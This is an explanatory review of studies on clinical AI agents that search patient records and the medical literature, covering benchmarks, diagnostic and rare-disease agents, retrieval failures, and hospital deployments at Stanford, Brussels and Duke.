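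Wu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from searching in several rounds, not from access to more of the record. The X-ray results support this, because giving either model the full record hardly improved on curated input. But on text, Sol scored 59.6 with the full record in one prompt and 59.3 with repeated search, so access to the rest of the record was enough to explain its whole gain.

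The full-record prompt might have done even better if it had always contained the full record. The researchers limited prompts to 100,000 tokens, and the record was too long for 952 of the 1,800 text questions (53%), so the models didn't see the oldest entries. Many current models accept longer prompts.

The comparison with a single round of searches is also hard to interpret. Opus 5 scored 5.4 points lower on text when it had to send all its requests at once, but some of that loss probably comes from faulty queries, because a model limited to one round can't look up column names first or correct a query that fails. For Sol with X-rays, the difference between one round and several was only about 1.4 points, which could be chance.

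One case shows how a second round of searching can help. The agent had to predict which drug a patient would receive next. Its first search returned an earlier prescription for a blood thinner and an order for a CT scan. It then requested the scan report, which described a large bleed in the brain, and correctly predicted a drug that reverses the blood thinner. With only one round, the model had to choose its searches before it had seen the scan order. It never requested the report, and it predicted the blood thinner, a drug that would have been dangerous for this patient.

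In another case, Sol had the deciding fact in its prompt but didn't use it. The question was which unit a patient would move to next, and an entry in the record, about a quarter of the way through the prompt, showed where the patient had gone after a similar visit two weeks earlier. Sol answered with a phrase from near the end of the prompt that wasn't the name of a unit. When it searched, it widened the time window and found the earlier visit.

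### The gain is largest for long records

Wu and colleagues also grouped the text questions by the length of the patient's record. The table shows how many F1 points higher or lower repeated search scored than each alternative.

| Record length in tokens | Questions | Opus 5, against curated input | Opus 5, against full record | Sol, against curated input | Sol, against full record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
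| Under 30,000 | 467 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −1.8 |
| 30,000 to 83,000 | 381 | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 83,000 to 250,000 | 432 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Over 250,000 | 520 | +4.6 | +2.1 | +5.3 | +1.3 |

Almost all of Sol's overall gain over curated input came from the longest records. Sol gained 5.3 points on the 520 questions about these records, out of 1,800 in total, which contributed about 1.5 points to its overall gain of 1.6. For Opus 5, the longest records contributed about 1.3 of the 2.2 points gained.

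The curated input for the text questions contained at most 100 events from the previous 24 hours. A fixed rule selected them, so nobody judged whether they were relevant. For the invented patient with low sodium, the rule would include today's value of 121 and the admission note but leave out the normal value from January and the old thiazide prescription. The longer a patient's history, the more such a rule leaves out. An agent that does better than a model given this input might not do better than a model given evidence that a doctor had picked from the record.

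Search also made some scores worse. Opus 5 improved in 10 of the 19 question categories and Sol in 13. Opus 5 lost 8 to 9 points in three text categories: the next imaging examination, the next laboratory and microbiology tests, and which table the next event would appear in. These categories have only 40 to 80 questions each, and Sol gained 11.2 points on the laboratory and microbiology questions, so the losses may be partly chance. Opus 5's largest gain, 13.3 points on predicting the next type of order, may also be partly chance because it is based on 40 questions.

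On questions about risks, Opus 5 scored 81.7 with search and 82.2 without. A day of recent data was apparently enough for most of these questions. Search helped most clearly with listing all the conditions a patient had during an intensive care stay, where the evidence is spread over an X-ray and several tables. It added 10.5 points for Opus 5 and 15.8 for Sol.

Search had mixed effects on three other models. On text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.7 points lower with search, and the open models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 changed by less than a point. With X-rays, Opus 4.6 gained 5.1 points, more than Opus 5 or Sol, but about 3.6 of those points came from the 120 questions about lists of conditions.

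The size of such gains depends on the baseline, as two versions of *ClinSeekAgent* show. In the earlier version, in which the agent could also search the web, Wu and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 scored 47.5 on questions with X-rays when given curated input and 62.6 when it searched, a gain of 15.1 points. In the current version, the scores are 57.2 and 62.4, a gain of 5.2 points. The gain shrank by about two thirds, mostly because the score with curated input rose by nearly 10 points. Better prompts may be one reason for that rise. The current curated prompts include up to four X-rays and the text of their reports, while in one example from the earlier version, the model failed because its curated input lacked imaging evidence.

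### Starting from the raw tables

Scores are much lower on AgentEHR-Bench, in which an agent starts from a patient's raw MIMIC tables and must list items such as diagnoses, laboratory tests and procedures. Wu and colleagues ran several models on 500 of its questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average F1, 38.8, with scores ranging from 47.0 for diagnoses to 27.3 for transfers between hospital units. Opus 5 scored 31.6, although it had beaten Sol on the other test.

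An F1 of 38.8 is hard to interpret because no doctors took the test. The record before the cut-off may not determine which blood test someone ordered next, so even an expert might score far below 100.

Liao and colleagues, who created the benchmark, reported a best average of 28.8 in January 2026, but the two figures are not directly comparable because theirs includes a sixth task, predicting prescriptions, on which models did badly. Without that task, their best system would have averaged 30.8. Their time filter was also looser, and in one case it let the agent read a discharge summary that staff stored about half an hour after the cut-off.

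An agent that searches for a long time can have the same problem as a model that reads a long record, because its search results accumulate in the prompt. A common remedy is to replace older results with a summary. Liao and colleagues found that this lowered the F1 of Grok-4.1-fast, a model from xAI, from 25.0 to 22.4. The summary may drop a result that looks irrelevant early in the search but matters later, like the daughter's remark about the thiazide.

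Keeping all the results and adding a summary raised the score to 26.1. It reached 28.8 when the agent could also consult lessons from earlier practice cases. Replacing results with summaries did help a smaller model, Qwen3-Next-80B, whose score rose from 18.0 to 19.9.

Models can also learn to search better. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, on about 2,600 of Sol's searches, and its average F1 rose from 19.5 to 35.6. This was higher than the scores of Opus 5 and a related model with 11 times as many parameters, which scored 28.1. After training, it wrote complex database queries, such as ones that join two tables, for 53% of questions, up from 0.8%, and read imaging reports or discharge notes for 74%, up from 12%. The training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so some of the gain may not carry over to other records or tasks.

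### A long prompt, retrieval or an agent

Most MIMIC questions concern a single hospital stay, but many patients have illnesses that last for years. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt et al., 2026) studies multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that doctors often treat with one drug combination after another. The paper uses 44,962 German documents about 811 patients at a Munich hospital, and tests four methods on 469 questions about 100 of these patients.

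Two oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) settled their disagreements. The questions have three levels of difficulty. A simple question might ask whether the patient was taking a certain drug on a given date. Harder ones require several documents, for instance to find every period when the patient took it. The hardest require applying a list of medical criteria, such as those for treatment with modified immune cells (CAR-T therapy).

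All four methods used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that the hospital could run on its own computers:

- **Simple RAG** searched once and gave the model the best-matching passages.
- **Iterative RAG** rewrote the question as several searches, then searched again if the evidence seemed insufficient.
- **The long prompt** contained the patient's documents and laboratory values, newest first, until it was full.
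- **The agent** planned its steps, searched documents and laboratory values separately, and could use calculators for medical scores.

The table shows how often each method agreed with the experts.

| Method | All questions | Simple | Several documents | Criteria | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple RAG | 71.5% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 48.9% | 2.3 seconds |
| Iterative RAG | 75.4% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 55.4% | 6.6 seconds |
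| Long prompt | 75.8% | 85.0% | 75.7% | 55.7% | 5.0 seconds |
| Agent | 79.6% | 86.2% | 79.5% | 65.1% | 20.9 seconds |

The agent did best overall, and its lead was largest on the hardest questions. It also seemed to help most with the longest records, where it scored 75.3% compared with 61.8% for the long prompt, but that group had only 10 patients.

However, the agent had an advantage unrelated to searching. It could consult 41 sets of written instructions, which Moll and colleagues call skills, and the other methods did not get these. The skills explain, for example, how to reconstruct a patient's treatment history and what to do when a planned drug differs from the one the patient received. Without the skills, the agent's overall score fell to 76.6%, less than a point above the long prompt. On the hardest questions it fell to 53.3%, slightly below the long prompt. No other part of the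 agent mattered nearly as much. Removing its plan or its structured memory lowered the score by at most 0.4 points.

Most of the agent's lead therefore seems to come from expert instructions. Moll and colleagues did not test a long prompt that included the same instructions, so it isn't clear how much an agent would add beyond them.

The lead also depended on the model:

| Model | Iterative RAG | Long prompt | Agent |
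| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 68.2% | 72.0% | 77.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.1% | 68.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76.5% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 82.4% | 81.3% | 81.6% |

The best score in the experiment came from gemma-4-31B, a fairly small Google model, with iterative RAG. The agent most helped the models that scored lower with the other methods. Choosing a better model would have raised the score more than building an agent around gpt-oss-120b, and might also have produced faster answers.

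When a record fits comfortably in the prompt, these results and those of Wu and colleagues give little reason to build a search agent. A long prompt is simpler and, in the myeloma study, took about a quarter of the time. Search becomes more useful when the record is too long for the prompt, or when one finding determines what to look for next, as with the brain bleed. But hospitals should test an agent against a long prompt, using the same model and instructions for both.

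### How serious the remaining mistakes are

Moll and colleagues also compared the agent's errors in its worst run with disagreements between the oncologists. In that run, 115 answers differed at least partly from the experts' consensus. The senior haematologist judged 57 of these to be errors, or 12.2% of all questions. In most of the others, either both answers were defensible or the agent was right and the consensus was wrong. The two oncologists had disagreed on a similar share of questions (13.6%).

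The agent's errors were more serious, though. The haematologist judged that 33 of its 57 errors could change a patient's treatment, compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements between oncologists. That is 7.0% of all questions for the agent and 2.6% for the oncologists. The haematologist had also drafted the questions and knew which answers came from the agent, which may have influenced these judgements. A second doctor, who reclassified 46 of the answers without seeing the first ratings, mostly agreed with the haematologist.

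Checking the agent's citations would catch only some of its errors. In a sample of 48 answers that differed from the consensus, the cited documents fully supported about half. Some of those answers were defensible, but a wrong answer can also have a convincing source, such as an old letter about a drug the patient has since stopped taking.

### An agent that takes the history and orders the tests

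*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of emergency cases as Hager and colleagues. Its agent, MIRA, questions a simulated patient by text chat, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. The simulated patient is another language model, which answers from the history in the real patient's notes. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, so newer models might do better.

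The test has 574 MIMIC cases, covering eight diagnoses. Four are the abdominal conditions from the 2024 study, and the others are pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pancreatic cancer and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases overall, from 98.6% for appendicitis down to 72.4% for pneumonia.

Doctors diagnosed 311 of the cases using the same simulated patients and tools as MIRA. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians.

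This is a large improvement on the models of 2024, which were right about half the time when they had to request the evidence. Ferber and colleagues show that an agent can gather enough evidence to diagnose these cases. But they did not run MIRA with all the evidence supplied, so we don't know whether it would do better or worse that way.

### What the reviewers objected to

In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, one referee objected that every case fitted one of eight single-diagnosis templates, whereas emergency patients often have several illnesses or vague symptoms. Another pointed out that all the patients had needed admission and that the researchers had left out ambiguous cases.

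Ferber and colleagues reply that they chose the eight conditions for being common or causing common symptoms. They say their manual review removed only 26 of 600 cases, all because essential information was missing, not because they were difficult. But an earlier step had kept only cases where the emergency department's diagnosis matched the final one, which excludes patients whose doctors were wrong or unsure at first. Those patients may benefit most from a second opinion.

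To test admission decisions further, the researchers added 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism. About half of the patients could safely go home. MIRA admitted everyone who needed it. Of the patients who could have gone home, it also admitted 30% of those with pulmonary embolism and 14% of those with pneumonia.

The referees also questioned the simulated responses. If MIRA or a doctor requested a test that the real patient never had, the system returned "N/A". In a hospital, the test would produce a result, which might be misleading. An "N/A" can also be a clue, since it reveals that the original doctors didn't think the test was needed.

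A stronger objection was that the simulated patient describes its symptoms more clearly than a real patient would. Its answers come from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis, so one referee called it a "perfect historian". Ferber and colleagues responded with checks showing that the simulated patient answered rephrased questions consistently 99.4% of the time. It did not reveal the diagnosis early in any of 933 conversations, or in response to 880 attempts to trick it into doing so.

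These checks rule out an obvious leak, but the referee was worried that the simulated patient tells the same clear story every time. Ferber and colleagues also argue that MIRA and the doctors questioned the same simulated patient, so any advantage was equal. This is a fair defence of the comparison, although doctors are less used to taking a history by text chat. The 88.9% could still be lower with real patients who forget things or contradict themselves. The referee accepted that only a study with real patients could settle this.

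Another concern was that MIRA was more accurate than the board-certified physicians because it ordered more tests. It requested 51.1% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, while the physicians requested 28.3%. Ferber and colleagues reply that blood tests are cheap, that MIRA ordered no more scans than the physicians did, and that it ordered only about half of the blood tests the hospital had ordered. The extra tests may still explain some of MIRA's lead.

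Peer review also changed the comparison between MIRA and the doctors. In the first version, MIRA matched 94.6% of the medicines that patients took before admission and the doctors matched 5.1%, largely because doctors got no credit for writing "continue home meds". Ferber and colleagues corrected the scoring. The first version also compared MIRA only with the group that included four residents. Ferber and colleagues added the board-certified physicians after the referees objected.

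The researchers who tested MIRA declined a request to add several thousand more cases because their sample was already larger than those in related work. They did warn that GPT-4o may have seen MIMIC data during training. If it had, the 88.9% result would overstate how well MIRA diagnoses new patients.

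## What does searching the medical literature add to the patient's record?

The medical literature adds evidence about what tends to happen in groups of people to the record's facts about one person. For example, the literature shows that thiazides can cause low sodium, but only the record or the family can show whether the invented woman with low sodium still takes one. An agent that has read her whole record still needs the literature to know how fast her doctors can safely raise her sodium.

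Studies also give only rates, so a study in which a treatment helped 70 of 100 patients can't show whether it will help this patient. Details from her record can place her in a smaller group with a different rate. For instance, her potassium is low, and patients with low potassium are more likely to suffer brain damage if their sodium rises too fast.

### Checking that the evidence fits the patient

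To use a guideline or study, an agent has to break it down into conditions and compare each one with the patient's record. For the invented patient, the comparison might look like this:

| Condition in the literature | What is known about her | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusion with low sodium calls for concentrated saline at once | Confused, sodium 121 mmol/L | Met |
| SIADH requires at least a week without diuretics | Her daughter reports that she stopped the thiazide a month ago | Met, if the daughter is right |
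| SIADH also requires concentrated urine that contains sodium | No urine tests yet | Unknown |
| Low potassium adds to the danger of a fast rise in sodium | Potassium 3.1 mmol/L | Met |

The agent has to keep "unknown" as a separate result, because the missing urine tests could either support SIADH or rule it out.

An agent can cite a paper correctly and still give wrong advice. Suppose it reads only the medication table, recommends stopping the thiazide and waiting, and cites a paper showing that the drug's effect wears off within two weeks. The paper exists and supports the claim, but the patient stopped the drug a month ago. A doctor who checked only the paper would miss the mistake.

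### An agent for cancer treatment

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for planning cancer treatment, built before MIRA. The system gave GPT-4 access to about 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents, Google, PubMed (an index of medical papers) and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them. Other tools could describe a scan, measure a tumour or predict mutations from images of tissue.

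The agent first used these tools to learn more about the patient, then split the question into up to 12 smaller searches of the documents. For each search, the software fetched the 40 closest passages, and a second model reordered them and kept the top ten. The reordering is meant to lower the rank of passages that closely match the search but don't answer the question, such as one stating that a drug is *not* approved.

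The test used 20 fictional patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system, and 109 points that a complete set of answers should contain. GPT-4 alone covered 30.3% of the points and the agent covered 87.2%. But GPT-4 alone couldn't see the images, and in some cases it wrongly assumed that a tumour had grown or disappeared. Ferber and colleagues did not test the literature search without the image tools, so the gain of 57 percentage points doesn't show how much the literature added.

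Four clinicians also checked the agent's statements and citations. They judged 223 of 245 statements correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful. Of the 257 citations, 194 supported the agent's statement, 59 were irrelevant and 4 contradicted it. The citation check only compared each statement with its source, so it doesn't establish that the source applied to the patient.

The agent did check this in at least two cases. The patient's description and the tissue analysis conflicted on whether the patient had a mutation, and a drug that targets a mutation is unlikely to help a patient without it. The agent pointed out the conflict, recommended another genetic test and described the treatment options for each result.

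*Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, concludes that this small simulated study demonstrates technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness.

### Rare diseases

Few doctors have seen many patients with any one rare disease, so published cases should be especially useful. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which translates a patient's symptoms into standard terms, then searches medical websites, papers and a bank of earlier cases. DeepRare proposes up to five diagnoses, looks up each disease and compares it with the patient's symptoms. If it rules out all of them, it searches more widely.

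Across seven public datasets, DeepRare's first diagnosis was right in 57.2% of cases on average, compared with 33.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model without these tools. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right when the system had only some of its parts. These results used GPT-4o for the first four datasets and DeepSeek-V3 for the last.

| Dataset | Patients | Model alone | With similar cases | With search, tools and self-check | Everything |
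| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MME (research papers) | 40 | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS (case reports) | 624 | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| LIRICAL (research papers) | 370 | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| HMS (a German clinic) | 88 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Xinhua Hospital, diseases missing from the case bank | 153 | 26.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The largest gains came from finding similar cases, in datasets where the case bank held close matches. Gains were much smaller for the German and Shanghai patients, who are a better guide to what a hospital could expect. In the Shanghai group, the full system correctly diagnosed 17 more patients than the model alone. The MME cases also come from published papers, so a web search could in principle find the paper about the patient the system is meant to diagnose.

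The table's fifth column combines the literature search with diagnostic programs and the self-check, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the search. Zhao and colleagues also tested a simpler version of DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval, which raised its average from 27.1% to 31.3%. The whole gain came from the 40 MME cases, and the average across the other six datasets fell by just over one percentage point. Retrieval therefore doesn't reliably help even with rare diseases, and much of DeepRare's advantage probably comes from how it uses what it finds.

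In the hospital datasets, adding genetic data improved DeepRare's diagnoses more than any search did. Its first diagnosis was correct for 69.1% of 168 patients in Shanghai with genetic data, up from 39.9% without it, and for 63.6% of 162 patients in Hunan, up from 33.3%. Genetic data are facts about the patient, although DeepRare needs outside databases to interpret them. The comparison favours genetic data, because genetic testing had also confirmed the diagnoses used as correct answers. Exomiser, a conventional program that DeepRare uses as one of its tools, reached 55.9% and 58.0% respectively on the same patients.

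In another test, five experienced rare-disease doctors and DeepRare received the same lists of symptoms for 163 patients. DeepRare's first diagnosis was right for 64.4% of patients, and the doctors' for 54.6% on average. The doctors could use search engines, so access to the literature doesn't explain the difference. But they had less information than in a clinic, where they could examine the patient.

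Specialists reviewed DeepRare's references in 180 cases and judged 95.4% of the references accurate, meaning the source was reliable and relevant to the system's diagnosis. DeepRare's first diagnosis was wrong in about four out of ten cases overall, so many of these accurate references probably supported the wrong disease.

Zhao and colleagues also had specialists review 200 cases in which the right diagnosis was not among the five DeepRare suggested. In 82 cases, it weighed the patient's findings wrongly, for example by focusing on a common antibody and neglecting a very low enzyme level that pointed to a particular disease. In 77, it chose a disease with nearly the same symptoms as the right one, and telling such diseases apart often takes a genetic test. The specialists attributed only five failures to misuse of retrieved evidence. However, they classified the finished answers, so some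 of the other errors may have started with a search that never found the right disease.

Details can also disappear before the search begins. DeepRare reduced "recurrent hypoglycemia after birth with convulsions" to "hypoglycemia; seizures", which leaves out that the low blood sugar kept returning and began after birth. A search based on the shorter version could return diseases that don't fit the child.

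### Web search and a bank of cases

*MultiDx* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to compare web search with other sources. The researchers tested the system on 300 published case reports, with DeepSeek-R1 as the model. The system could retrieve either similar patients or similar steps of reasoning from a database of 13,092 other cases. The researchers added one source at a time to the model, rather than removing sources. The last two columns separate diseases that appear in the case database from those that don't.

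| What the model received | Right first diagnosis | Disease in database | Disease not in database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case report only | 36.0% | 45.9% | 30.0% |
| Case report in a standard clinical format | 37.9% | 46.8% | 29.2% |
| With similar cases | 39.3% | 48.9% | 27.6% |
| With similar reasoning steps | 38.6% | 46.9% | 29.0% |
| With web search | 41.6% | 51.1% | 32.6% |
| All sources | 42.0% | 50.4% | 33.8% |

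Web search helped most, and adding all the other sources to it gained only 0.4 points, or about one patient in 300. Similar cases seemed to help when the database contained the patient's disease and to mislead the model when it didn't. But no single split of the 300 cases into these two groups makes the group scores average to the overall scores, so small differences between the scores mean little.

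Web search added 5.2 points for diseases in the database but only 2.6 for diseases missing from it. The missing diseases are probably rarer, and diseases with few published cases may also have little about them online.

Deng and colleagues blocked PubMed and some other sites so that the agent couldn't look up the test cases. This makes the test fairer but removes the main index of medical papers. The block may also be incomplete, because other websites can host the same case reports.

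Web search also made the model's reasoning less like the doctors'. On its own, the model gave 64.8% of the reasoning steps in the published case reports. It gave only 46.0% with web search and 66.2% with all sources. The search took about eight minutes per case, which may be acceptable for a disease that has puzzled doctors for years but not for a confused patient in an emergency department.

### When a search makes answers worse

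In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined where medical retrieval goes wrong. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style questions, both with and without passages retrieved from PubMed, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. Nine medical students and nine doctors in training assessed the answers.

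The researchers first listed the facts that a good answer to each question must contain, 1,924 in total. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of them. On average, 21.8% of the top 16 passages for each question were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the necessary facts.

The models also selected passages poorly. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it left about half of the relevant ones uncited. In one answer, it called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a real study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

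GPT-4o gave answers free of factual errors 68.0% of the time without retrieval and 62.0% with it, a difference of 12 answers out of 200. Some of this difference may be chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately on what was factual.

Retrieval also seemed to make the models omit necessary facts when the search found no support for them. Llama covered 46.7% of these facts without retrieval and 39.4% with it. For facts supported by a passage that Llama cited, coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1%, but this result is partly circular because a model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a passage about it.

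Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search. The model first answered without any passages, and the software used the model's reasoning as the search query. A filter trained on the annotators' judgements then removed passages it classified as irrelevant. The table shows accuracy on 2,374 exam-style questions and 1,278 difficult cases from *JAMA* and its sister journals.

| Model and test | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
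| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o, exam questions | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4, exam questions | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, journal cases | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o, journal cases | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4, journal cases | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

The improved search helped the weakest model most. GPT-5.4 did best without retrieval, though its one-point drop on exam questions with the improved search could be due to chance. Training already gives a strong model most of what textbooks and older papers contain, so retrieved passages add little and can still make its answers worse. Models released since then have more knowledge built in, but they may also be less affected by irrelevant passages.

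The improved search can also reinforce a wrong first guess. In one child's case, the model's first guess was parvovirus, so the search returned passages about it and none about ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had.

Weaker models don't always benefit either. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that retrieval gave five open models only small and inconsistent gains. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), adding textbook passages didn't significantly improve the scores of models with 4 billion parameters, while switching to a medically trained version added 6.8 points.

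These results are weak evidence about agents that decide when to search, because the software retrieved passages for every question. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that searching only at selected steps of the reasoning was as accurate as searching at every step. An agent could also draft an answer without searching, then look up only the facts it has low confidence in.

### Which questions need a search?

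A model can't have learned guidance that appeared after its training. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs, but their own tests contain few such questions. Finding the official guideline may not be enough, because guidelines can also be out of date. Ferber and colleagues point out that lung cancer guidelines sometimes lag behind trial results. Likewise, an agent that stopped at the 2022 British guidance on low sodium would find the limit on how fast to correct sodium but miss the dispute described in the October 2026 review.

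Models also need to search for local rules, because these may never have been public. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models to Recommend Head and Neck Cancer Clinical Trials* describes a system at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, that connected GPT-4 to a live database of the hospital's trials. The prompt listed the patient's diagnosis, biomarkers, cancer stage and treatment setting so the model could look for matching trials. A model cannot learn from training which trials are open this week or what a hospital's current antibiotic policy is.

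Searching the literature seems to help with rare diseases, but the gains depend on finding a close match. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested general and medical models on rare cases that guidelines don't cover. Both kinds struggled without retrieval. With five retrieved case reports, GPT-5.2 did better than specialised medical models given the correct report. This suggests that a strong model can benefit from retrieval when it lacks the relevant knowledge, even though GPT-5.4 did not benefit on the more familiar questions.

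Checking for drug interactions requires a current reference and an accurate list of what the patient takes. The reference is easier to provide. Medication lists are often out of date, so even with a current reference, an agent could warn about a drug the patient no longer takes or miss an interaction with one that isn't on the list. None of the experiments in this section measures interaction checking separately, so they don't show how much better current models would do it with search than without.

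For clinical calculations, an agent needs a reliable program more than a literature search. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes a test in which dedicated calculators cut GPT-based agents' errors from 64% to 4.8%, a better result than retrieval alone. The agent still has to take the right values from the patient's record.

Answering whether a patient has a condition, takes a drug or has already had a test mainly requires reading the record better. *MedicalBench* (2026) asked GPT-5 to identify medical concepts in notes. When the prompt also included short explanations of the relevant evidence in the note, GPT-5 correctly identified 241 of 352 concepts, up from 175, and made fewer false identifications. Some of the gain may come from explanations that name the answer, such as "a low hemoglobin level, which indicates anemia".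 But all the evidence was already in the note, so a literature search would not have helped to find it.

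## What have hospitals learned from connecting language models to whole records?

Clinicians use language models connected to patient records mainly to find facts and write summaries, and rarely to diagnose. In one randomised trial, staff finished such tasks more than a third faster with no loss of quality. Hospitals know much less about how often the models' errors affect care, and none of the reports from Stanford, Brussels and Duke measured whether patients did better.

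### What the systems can read

The three hospitals give the model the record in different ways, which roughly match the long prompt, simple retrieval and search agent in the myeloma study.

Stanford first gave its staff a secure chat website, but they had to copy text from the record by hand. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, ChatEHR, which opens inside the record and can assemble a patient's full timeline, up to 20 million tokens. The doctor chooses a period and the types of data, such as notes, laboratory results, medication orders, diagnostic reports and records from other institutions. If the result is too long for one prompt, the software splits it into parts, has a model read them in parallel and combines the answers. This could hide a contradiction, for example if the daughter's remark about the invented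 patient with low sodium ended up in a different part from the patient's medication table.

Access to outside records helped in at least one case. Pathologists had tried almost 70 stains on a lymph node sample and couldn't identify the cancer. ChatEHR found a specific diagnosis from another institution, so the pathologists showed the case to skin pathology specialists and reached a definite answer.

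The second system runs inside Epic, a widely used record system, at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, describes this assistant, which was developed with the Université catholique de Louvain. Each prompt starts with the patient's age, sex, allergies, conditions, medicines and immunisations. The assistant then adds as many as 20 of the hospital's own documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters (roughly 8,000 words), and can add the 10 most recent letters and imaging reports from other providers in the region. The model can also search selected PubMed papers and the hospital's internal guidelines. The prompt's structured data doesn't include laboratory values, so a sodium of 121 might reach the model only if a document mentioned it.

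Duke's Scout is an agent that plans its own search of notes, reports, laboratory values, vital signs and uploaded documents. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, gives the example of a question about how a drug affected a patient's laboratory values. Scout can first find out when doctors ordered the drug, then look for results from that period.

All three systems read imaging reports, but none of the papers describes a model examining the images themselves.

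A tool with access to a record may still use little of it. According to Yesil Science (2026), an August 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai found that Epic's own summary tool invented details and used only a small part of the available notes. How serious the low use of notes is depends on what counts as "used". A note that the software never passed to the model could not affect the summary, but one that the model received and took nothing from may have contained only copied text.

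### Who uses them, and for what

About 7,000 Stanford clinicians can get access to ChatEHR, and 1,075 had completed the training by the time of the report. Around 100 use it on a given day, and they ask roughly three questions each. Shah and colleagues report 23,000 sessions in the first three months, but this is probably the number of responses, because they also count 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 responses over almost the same period.

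In Brussels, 1,028 people used the Louvain assistant between May and October 2025, after a pilot with 28 doctors. They had 14,910 conversations with it, or about 15 each. Roughly half of the users turned to it at least once a week.

Diagnosis, which MIRA did well with simulated patients, is a small part of what clinicians ask these systems to do. At Duke, 213 people asked Scout 6,641 questions in just over three months. About 54% of the questions were requests for a broad summary or review of the record, and 9% involved clinical reasoning. The pattern was similar in Brussels, where 37% of conversations were about finding specific information, 27% about summaries, 21% about writing notes and 11% about clinical decisions.

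Commercial products are also gaining access to patient records. Bruce (2026) reports in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* how hospital executives reacted when OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare was connected to Epic.

Few users rate the answers. In Brussels, users rated 5.8% of responses during the pilot and fewer than 1% afterwards, with 90 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. Duke's users rated 4.2% of interactions and gave 62.5% of those a 4 or 5 out of 5. At Stanford, only around 5% of users gave any ratings, about two-thirds of which were positive. People who rate an answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and a doctor can't mark down a summary for an omission they haven't noticed. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals need other ways to monitor such systems, such as reviewing a random sample of conversations.

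### Do they save time?

The best evidence comes from Duke's trial. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed 10 cases of a kind they handled at work, such as preparing a patient's history for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five cases with Scout and five with the record alone, and which set came first was random. None knew the patients beforehand. A typical case took 9.7 minutes without Scout and 6.0 minutes with it, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31% to 44%). These times include waiting for Scout's answers.

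Senior doctors then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones came from Scout. Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.24), while accuracy and relevance were about the same. Each type of task was scored by only one doctor, who had also designed it. Participants reported less mental effort with Scout but felt that they had performed slightly worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident about facts they have found themselves.

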